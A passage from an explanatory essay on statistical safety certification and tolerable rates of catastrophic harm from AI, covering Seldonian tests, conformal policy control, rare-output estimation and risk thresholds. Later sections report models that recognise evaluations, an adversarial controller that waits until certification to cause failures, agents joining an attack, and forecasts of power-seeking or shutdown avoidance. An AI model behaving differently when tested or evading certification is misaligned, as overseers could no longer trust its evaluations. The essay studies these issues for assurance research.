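The framework allows several constraints, each with its own δ, so the designers could add a second one that counts only comas. But 150 days without a coma support an upper limit no lower than about 2% per day. To support a limit of one in 100,000 per day, the algorithm would need 300,000 days without a coma under the new policy, or more than 800 years for one patient. Until then, the correct output is "no solution found". The patient still needs treatment in the meantime, so this result is only as safe as the treatment they already have.

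### Repeated tests

Makers who update the van's policy every month need a new certificate each time, and each certificate has up to a δ chance of being wrong. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the chance of at least one wrong certificate in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017). At δ = 5%, the correction raises the upper bound for twelve monthly updates from 10% to 60%.

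The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the tests. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that has to work with unfamiliar robots. Its algorithm receives a fixed list of candidate policies, tests each at δ divided by the number of candidates, and returns the best of those that pass.

With the exact bound, keeping the total chance of error at 5% over 12 updates takes about 5,500 clean trips per test for a limit of 0.001, instead of 2,995. Comparing 100 candidates raises this to about 7,600. The number of trips per test grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so increasing confidence takes far fewer extra trips than demonstrating a lower catastrophe rate.

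Dividing δ works when the makers fix the list of candidates before looking at the test data, but not when an engineer sees "no solution found", changes the training settings and reuses the same test trips until a policy passes. The incremental algorithm that Thomas and colleagues recommend has a mild form of this problem because it keeps old test trips for later tests, even though their results influenced which policies the system ran next and therefore which candidates it considered. They accept the small bias because the larger test set gives much tighter bounds. The hill-climbing results suggest that this was reasonable for average return, but nobody could check the size of the bias at one failure in a billion.

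### Changed conditions and false records

A certificate applies only if the future resembles the data. Thomas and colleagues say that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason. Zorzi and colleagues assume that the other robots keep choosing actions as they did in the recorded data. The van's makers would struggle to defend this assumption about pedestrians, who might step out more often if they learned that the van always stopped for them. Trips recorded before they learned this would then understate the danger.

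The records also have to be correct. In an exact test with no permitted failures, recording one fatal crash as a safe trip can turn a rejection into a certificate. Importance weights can make a single false record even more damaging. If someone adds a false successful trip with a weight of 14,000 to 100,000 genuine trips, the estimated share of safe trips rises by 14 percentage points. Capping large weights reduces the effect, but the guarantee covers only chance variation in correctly recorded data.

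### Holding a policy back instead of rejecting it

A Seldonian algorithm either accepts a candidate or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far a new policy may depart from one that is already safe. They start with a safe policy and an optimized one, and use

π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π_opt(a|x), β × π_safe(a|x) ).

β caps how much more likely an action can become than under the safe policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a van must either squeeze past a parked car or wait, and the safe policy squeezes past 1% of the time while the optimized one does so 50% of the time. With β = 2, squeezing past is capped at 0.02 and waiting stays at 0.5. After rescaling, the van squeezes past 3.8% of the time. The result is the safe policy when β is small enough and the optimized policy when β is large enough.

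The algorithm chooses β from data recorded under the safe policy. It starts with a cautious value and raises it step by step. Each time, it reweights the recorded losses and adds an allowance for the worst possible outcome of the next action. It stops before the total exceeds the chosen limit α.

This gives a different kind of guarantee, which limits the expected loss averaged over both the data used to choose β and the next action. With an unchanged policy and no failures in n trials, the limit is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so 999 clean trials are enough for a limit of 0.001. Those 999 trials give only 63% confidence that the policy's own failure probability is below 0.001, and 95% confidence would take 2,995 clean trials.

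Prinster and colleagues say that neither kind of guarantee is always stronger. An average limit of 0.001 allows one calibration in 1,000 to produce a policy that always fails, while a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 5% allows this in one run in 20. The exact failure-free test is much better than that worst case, because a policy that often fails rarely passes it. The chance that a given candidate completes 2,995 clean trips and then crashes on its first trip in service is at most about one in 8,000.

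The conformal guarantee has an extra term that matters for rare catastrophes. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and α is below one half, the limit is

expected loss ≤ α + (1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were replaced by another. With α = 0.001 and ε = 1%, the limit on the expected loss is about 0.011, eleven times the intended value. The proof also uses exact weights, which are too hard to compute in practice, so the algorithm approximates them.

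The experiments needed only much looser limits. On three datasets, an algorithm that chose which examples to learn from next kept its violation rate at the 20% target. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial biomolecular design task, where a failed proposal uses up one evaluation. Without the control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Moderate limits, with α above 60%, slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer trials. The van's makers would first need a policy that already met the catastrophe limit, because the method assumes a safe starting policy.

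### Certificates for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. In ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a scoring model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to earn high scores. Chittepu and colleagues train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The language model learns to maximize helpfulness while keeping its average harm score below a limit. Training adds a safety margin to the harm score so that the model is more likely to pass the final test, a t-test on held-out prompts. The algorithm returns the model only if it passes.

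The first experiment repeated the whole procedure 30 times with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 training examples and δ = 10%. Every model passed the test, and checks on a large separate set of prompts found no wrong certificates. With no errors in 30 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of wrong certificates is 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. A second experiment used a larger model and tested five limits, with one run for each. The new method met all five, while an earlier method without a held-out test failed to meet the two strictest.

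The certificate covers the average harm score, so it doesn't limit how many responses are harmful. In a comparison with the earlier method, the harm model still classed 1% to 3% of the certified method's responses as harmful.

The meaning of the limit is also uncertain, because the harm model learns only from differences between the scores of two responses. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human comparisons equally well, but it could push the average above zero and make a model that had passed the test fail it. Chittepu and colleagues left out the earlier method's extra training terms, which pushed the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. They also warn that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, although users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

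Developers could instead label each response as harmful or not and define g using the largest share of harmful responses they would tolerate. The larger experiment reserved 4,000 examples for the safety test. If none of the responses were harmful and the labels were correct, the exact bound would support a limit of about one harmful response in 1,300 at 95% confidence. A model that answered a million prompts a day could still produce about 750 harmful responses daily within that limit.

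## What rate could be tolerable for irreversible global harm

A developer might accept 750 harmful responses a day if each did only minor, reversible damage, but the deaths of a billion people, or of everyone, would be irreversible. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, for example if people lost control of a very capable system or used one to make a biological weapon. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. We can ask what level of risk would be low enough without settling how high the risk is now.

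### The engineering argument

The case for treating a global catastrophe like an aircraft failure has three premises:

1. Every activity carries some risk, so a limit of zero would rule out everything.
2. The worse an outcome is, the more rarely it may happen.
3. A worldwide catastrophe differs from a plane crash only in how bad it is.

If all three are true, a tolerable rate exists and is extremely low.

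The premise that some risk is unavoidable is hard to reject. An asteroid or a pandemic could end humanity whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, so a rule against any chance of extinction would rule out every option. Aviation regulators already apply the premise about severity, but their scale ends at two or more deaths, and someone would have to extend it to a billion. Most objections concern the last premise, that extending the scale this way makes sense.

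### From one airliner to a billion deaths

At the Concorde standard's limit of 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures per flight hour, the world's airlines would have about 7.7 crashes a year. With 130 people on each aircraft, that is about 1,000 deaths. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a catastrophe that kills a billion people is

1,000 ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻⁶ per year.

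Starting from a single airliner gives a much stricter tolerable rate. One aircraft at the limit, flying 3,000 hours a year, causes an average of 0.039 deaths a year. A catastrophe that kills a billion people would cause the same average if its probability were 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per year. The whole industry is the fairer comparison if the tolerable rate covers all the AI in the world and AI is at least as useful as flying. The single aircraft is a closer comparison for one AI model among thousands.

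A regulator might also weight large disasters more than proportionally. A billion deaths could destroy the food supply, hospitals and governments that the survivors need, which a billion separate deaths over many years would not. One way to express this is to raise the death toll to a power a:

limit for N deaths = 7.7 × (130 ÷ N)ᵃ per year.

| Weight given to a death toll | Limit for a billion deaths, per year | Limit for 8.2 billion deaths (everyone alive), per year |
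|---|---|---|
| Proportional (a = 1) | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a = 1.5 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Squared (a = 2) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Squaring the number of deaths would make one accident with 200 deaths count as much as 100 accidents with 20 deaths each, so a regulator could allow 2,000 deaths in small accidents to prevent 200 in a large one.

Existing limits for large accidents vary just as widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Scaled in proportion to deaths, these limits become 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁷ per year for a billion deaths. They are lower than the airline figure partly because each covers a narrower activity than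 all the world's flying.

Many regulators also limit each person's risk of death to one in a million per year. An extinction rate of 10⁻⁶ per year would expose each person to exactly that risk and so meet the limit, yet it amounts to 8,200 expected deaths a year. The case for a stricter figure therefore depends on what more is lost when everyone dies together.

### Counting people who are not yet born

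Extinction would also prevent every later birth. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard's probability, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He notes that the exposure, at its largest, includes all human life until the sun burns out. He is sceptical of the public debate about extinction and says that more mundane losses are far more likely.

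The table keeps the airline industry's 1,000 expected deaths a year and assumes 100 million births a year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life beginning a century from now counts 37% as much as one beginning today.

| Lives counted as lost in an extinction | Number | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Also future births, discounted by 1% a year | 18 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
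| Also all births for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Also all births for 5 billion years | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If all births over the next million years count, the limit for extinction must be 100,000 times stricter than the limit for a catastrophe that kills a billion people, although extinction kills only about eight times as many. This is because most future generations could still be born after a billion deaths. People who give future generations little weight will see a much smaller difference between the two catastrophes. The engineering argument can't settle how much weight to give them, because aircraft regulators have never had to decide that.

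### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a nuclear meltdown once in 10 million years, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Reports of his talks differ on the nuclear figure. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) also gives one in 10 million a year, as a requirement for European plants, while a column by Koch gives one in a million. Koch gives the same one in 100 million for extinction and compares it to the risk from an asteroid.

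Russell's limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, so he can't have scaled it by deaths. He put the toll of the Chernobyl disaster at around 4,000 in a conversation with Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Extinction would kill about 2 million times as many people. Proportional scaling from one reactor would give

10⁻⁷ × 4,000 ÷ (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year,

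and pooling the world's 400 or so reactors would still give only 2 × 10⁻¹¹. By the nuclear industry's standards, Russell's figure is generous to AI developers. It is stricter than the airline comparison, at 8 to 82 expected deaths a year instead of 1,000.

Mint quotes Russell as saying that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That roughly matches a 10% to 50% chance of extinction divided by his limit of one in 100 million a year, but the first figure is a total probability and the second is a yearly one. A 10% chance spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, or a million times his limit. Comparing yearly rates shrinks the gap at least tenfold, though a developer who accepted the estimate would still be far from meeting the limit.

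Stuart Russell wants a separate limit for each kind of harm. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarizes a talk in which he suggested that it might be acceptable for an AI system to impersonate a human once a month, while the acceptable risk of extinction might be one in 100 million per year. According to the summary, he expects companies to say they can't comply with any limit on risk, and he answers that nobody would accept that excuse from the makers of medicines or aeroplanes. Showing that a system meets such a limit is a separate problem from choosing the right one.

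### The Compton constant

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had to decide what chance of this was acceptable. Console & PC Gaming gives his estimate as less than one in three million. The number is usually traced to Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton, which is normally quoted as giving about three in a million as the chance above which he would have stopped the project. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, these two figures imply roughly 800 and 7,000 expected deaths from one test.

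Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students want AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release extremely powerful systems. They call the result the *Compton constant*, the probability that such a system would escape human control. Tegmark estimates a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 Guardian report copied on News Sniffer.

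The Compton constant only measures risk, so a regulator would still need a tolerable limit to compare it with. It is also a single probability for building a system, whereas Russell's figure applies to each year. A one-off probability suits a bomb test, which is over in seconds, but an AI system that stays in use for decades needs either a yearly rate or a probability for its whole working life.

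### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish a *risk threshold*, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be, from a *capability threshold*, which limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. Capabilities are much easier to test than risks, but the same capability can be harmless or disastrous depending on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

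They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. For example, suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 10⁻⁴ a year to the chance of a major biological attack. If 100 people a year would attempt one, and a model at some level of skill raised each person's chance of success by one in 100,000, the model would add 10⁻³ a year, ten times the limit. Reaching that level would then trigger safeguards that have to stop at least nine in ten of those attempts.

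Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and AI risk estimates are unreliable enough to make this easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They leave the number to society and consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define it.

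European law has not set a tolerable rate for irreversible global harm. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the code's safety chapter, under which a developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Otherwise the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. Developers write their own acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of model capability, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The code's provisions on acceptance set no maximum probability, and its example of a quantitative estimate contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" paired with "X-Y EUR damage".

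CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the code, developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but can't adjust it just before a release, because they must define the criteria beforehand. This prevents developers from changing the limit when it suits them, as Koessler and colleagues fear they might, but they can still choose a loose limit at the start.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all defined capability thresholds, but that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Google had promised to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, which Koessler and colleagues call a very vague risk threshold. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 rates misalignment risk as "low", a word that could mean one in a thousand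 or one in 100 million.

### People who cannot opt out

Nobody could opt out of a worldwide catastrophe the way people can choose not to fly. Russell calls it a dereliction of duty for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as quoted in Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026).

Defenders of a numerical limit can reply that people who live near a reactor or under a flight path never formally consented either. Governments accept risks on their behalf, sometimes after a public consultation. Governments can also protect some groups more strictly, as American rules for oil and gas facilities do for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

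That reply works best when the people at risk can vote out the government that accepted the risk. The American nuclear safety goals cover the population within 50 miles of a plant. In a global catastrophe, most of the people at risk live under other governments, and future generations can't vote at all. The objection is therefore strongest against a company or a single country choosing the limit for everyone, but it leaves open whether some limit could be legitimate.

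### Losses that nobody can repair

The permitted rate of plane crashes is tolerable partly because, after a crash, investigators look for the cause, engineers correct it and insurers compensate the families. In the talk that Stellar Moments summarizes, Russell describes liability as a powerful way to make AI safer, because companies would need insurance and insurers would demand safety measures. But after human extinction, no one would be left to pay or claim compensation.

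Averages are also less informative when the event can happen only once. Airlines at the Concorde limit would have eight crashes in most years, give or take a few. A world at Russell's limit would average 82 deaths a year, but in any given year either nobody or everyone would die of this cause.

Death is already irreversible for the person who dies, yet societies accept some risk of it. Giving extinction infinite weight would not help anyone choose, because every option carries some chance of it. Irreversibility is a good reason for a much lower limit and for demanding proof before release, because regulators who rely on learning from accidents would have no chance to correct a limit that was too loose. Russell asks for such proof in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, where he describes safety requirements as a barrier that a system may cross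 only after its makers demonstrate the necessary properties.

### Small yearly risks over a long time

A yearly limit of 10⁻⁴ sounds strict, but over a century it adds up to

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

| Yearly rate | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

A constant rate would have to be as low as Russell's to give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI for a million years. If the rate instead began at 10⁻⁴ per year and halved every decade as engineers learned more, the total risk would never exceed about 0.2%. A high rate for a few years could therefore be less dangerous than a moderate rate that lasted forever.

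The risk can also accumulate across systems. A hundred models that each just meet a limit of 10⁻⁸ a year could together reach 10⁻⁶, so a regulator has to say whether the limit covers a model, a company or the world. American rocket regulators made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues warn against letting each company count only the risk it adds to what its competitors will cause anyway, because every company could then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to its competitors.

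### The cost of doing without

A limit on AI's risks could also prevent benefits, including protection against other catastrophes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, in a post (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*) about whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. The same arithmetic can justify taking risks. Suppose AI saved 10 million lives a year through better medicine. Counting only people alive today, this would outweigh an extinction risk of

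10⁷ ÷ (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.12% per year,

which is more than 100,000 times Russell's limit. Counting 10¹⁴ future lives reduces the break-even risk to 10⁻⁷, still ten times his limit.

Developers could often delay instead of giving up the benefits forever, an option this comparison leaves out. A five-year delay would lead to 50 million deaths in this example. Even counting only people alive today, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could easily believe a delay would lower it that much. One company's delay would achieve much less, because its competitors would carry on. According to Fortune (2026), Russell says the heads of the main AI companies want to stop racing but can't do so alone.

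Benefits are also hard to put on the same scale as deaths. Maritime regulators took the ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using company revenues to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that for AI, revenues would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries. They describe a common alternative, which is to set a maximum risk that applies regardless of cost and to keep risks below that limit as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

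A limit on the risk from AI alone could still forbid a system that made humanity safer. If war and pandemics carried a 10⁻⁴ annual risk of extinction, and AI halved that risk while adding 10⁻⁵ of its own, the total would fall to 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the risk from AI would be a thousand times Russell's limit. A regulator could avoid this by limiting humanity's total risk instead, but would then have to check the claimed reduction in other risks as strictly as the risk AI adds.

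## What evidence could show a low rate for advanced AI

If a regulator adopted Russell's limit of a one-in-100-million chance of human extinction per year, developers would need about 300 million years without an extinction to show with 95% confidence, from AI's operating record alone, that it meets the limit. A decade without one would show, at the same confidence, only that the risk is below about 26% a year. Evidence for a low rate would therefore have to come mainly from tests of smaller failures or from arguments about how the system works.

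### Five conditions for a statistical demonstration

Testing can demonstrate the delivery van's crash rate if the makers have:

- trials that they can repeat independently
- failures that people can survive and learn from
- test conditions like those of use
- a system that stays the same
- behaviour that does not depend on being tested

Developers can easily repeat a trial if it consists of one answer to one request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times each. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts at each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. But nobody can repeat the release of a powerful system. Copies of a system running side by side are not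 independent trials either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the same attack.

Simulation lets testers observe many failures without suffering the consequences. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs with safeguards off. Testers need only a few dozen runs to detect a rate that high, though it is not an estimate of harm in ordinary use. Extinction is different because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

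Test conditions are hard to match to real use because small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Rephrasing one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, using prompts that a program generates from random numbers. They warn that their probabilities apply to those prompts and do not estimate how often models do this in use.

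The systems also change often. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, attacked in 6.3% of the institute's runs, so its record would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra. Even one training run produces many versions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports eight failures in 100,000 runs of one saved version of a model. That count determines the rate only to within about a factor of two, and researchers would have to repeat it after further training.

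Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes tests could behave better in them than in real use, although recognition alone doesn't prove that it does.

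Advanced AI therefore meets these conditions for some narrow, harmless trials of a fixed model. It fails them for the catastrophe itself.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to measure lower rates by estimating the probability of outputs that never appear in ordinary testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three very small models. They chose single words or word fragments that each model would output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion inputs per case, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

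Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the chosen output and reweight the results. Their other methods don't need to find such an input. The better of these records the model's internal activity just before it outputs a word and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the chosen output.

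Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But a search can't help if the dangerous inputs are practically impossible to find, as when the model reacts only to a secret code. Wu and Hilton therefore still want methods that work from the model's internal activity. They also acknowledge that real dangers would involve long sequences of actions rather than single words.

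Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found serious errors. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and returned a probability of zero. The recombination method usually overestimated probabilities, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. The original evaluation had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real system.

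Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the model's internal activity. It had less bias, but its errors varied more from one output to another. When their scoring rule is set to penalize underestimates more heavily, the method that overestimates scores better. This setting seems right for a catastrophe, since an estimate of zero could lead someone to release a dangerous system.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would produce a complete harmful answer. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and reweighted them to match the original model. This took one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples as plain sampling. With 1,000 samples, some of their estimates were below one in a billion, but they could check their results only against 10,000 plain samples, far too few to verify rates that low. The method also requires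 access to the model's internals and another model to identify harmful answers.

Safety training makes such estimates more necessary. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that it makes bad responses so rare that testers may never see them, though they will still appear among millions of users. They demonstrated their sampling method on a harmless case, estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

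### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They measure the probability p, however small, that each prompt produces a given bad response, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it.

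Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Rarity of the prompt | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
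| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 9% |

A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no harmful answer, but a billion prompts are forecast to include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in 11.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

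They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were typically off by about a factor of ten. The questions were multiple choice, so the answers may not match what a model would do when it can act freely. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested, and the tested prompts came from the same source as those in the forecast.

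That common source mattered when Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. They note that the method assumes the line stays straight far beyond the data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million sets off a different kind of failure, a million test prompts will probably include no such prompt, and their scores may not reveal the failure.

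Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the forecasts' average squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Such training could make forecasts of ordinary harms much more useful. But it can correct only for kinds of failure that appear in its data, so it would not help forecast a kind of catastrophe that nobody had foreseen.

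### An adversary that waits for the certificate

All these estimates assume that behaviour in testing predicts behaviour in use. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculated how much harm is possible if an adversary deliberately breaks that link. The adversary waits until the system is certified before interfering, much as some cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

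Let n be the total number of trials, S₀ the trial at which an untouched system would earn its certificate, and v the probability of a failure on each trial once the adversary acts. The expected number of failures after certification is then

v × E[ number of trials left after S₀ ].

Suppose the van never crashes by itself and earns its certificate after 3,000 clean trips. A hacker then causes a crash on 1% of trips. If the van makes 100,000 trips in total, 97,000 of them come after the test, and the expected number of crashes is 0.01 × 97,000 = 970. A test ten times as long would reduce this to 700, but only because fewer trips would remain after it. If the certificate permits 97,000 further trips regardless of the test's length, the expected number is still 970.

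The proof covers any test, including one that adapts to the results or uses secret random choices, because the test records of the attacked and untouched systems follow exactly the same probabilities. It has four main assumptions:

- The adversary can tell when the system has been certified.
- The certificate is permanent, and nobody acts on later results.
- The adversary can leave no trace during the test.
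- The adversary still has access afterwards.

Singh tried the strategy on simulated robots that shared a workspace and were directed by language models. After certification, the interference led to commands that brought the robots too close in 34 of 36 episodes. Such commands also occurred in 23% to 45% of earlier runs without interference, and they did not necessarily mean that the robots touched. In a simulated banking task, interference added an average of 1.98 security violations over four tasks.

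A language model with an adversarial goal could also carry out the strategy without seeing the certificate, given only unreliable hints about whether the test was still running. The probability it assigned to the test being over averaged 7% during testing and 74% afterwards, and it interfered mostly in the later period.

These experiments don't show that models adopt such a strategy on their own, since Singh gave the controller its goal. But the theorem would also apply to a model that hid its own intentions perfectly. Developers who can examine a model's internal activity may avoid the problem, because the theorem concerns evaluators who see only behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs broad enough to include every situation the model might meet in use. This would require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities,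 which their methods can't yet provide.

Continued monitoring helps with failures that repeat. When a monitor could withdraw permission to operate, violations in the banking tests fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, though the system also completed fewer tasks. Withdrawing permission after the first failure is too late if that failure is irreversible.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

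A developer might instead offer a theoretical argument that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an argument can support only a limited claim. If A means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The calculation in a safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a poor model or a mistake in the arithmetic. In 1954, the American Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected yield, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

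Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk of extinction at 10⁻⁸ a year, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the risk is one in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then

10⁻⁸ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶ per year,

or a hundred times the claimed figure. As with a simulator that may omit a failure mode, refining the calculation would barely help. The same limit applies to any argument, including a mathematical proof about the real world.

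If a safety argument is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is whatever it would be without the argument, so the overall estimate depends on that risk too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Most physicists would have considered this very unlikely even without a detailed safety argument. People disagree far more about AI. On Hubinger's estimate, the risk without a safety argument is about 1% a year. For an argument to bring that down to Russell's limit, the chance that it is flawed would have to be below one in a million.

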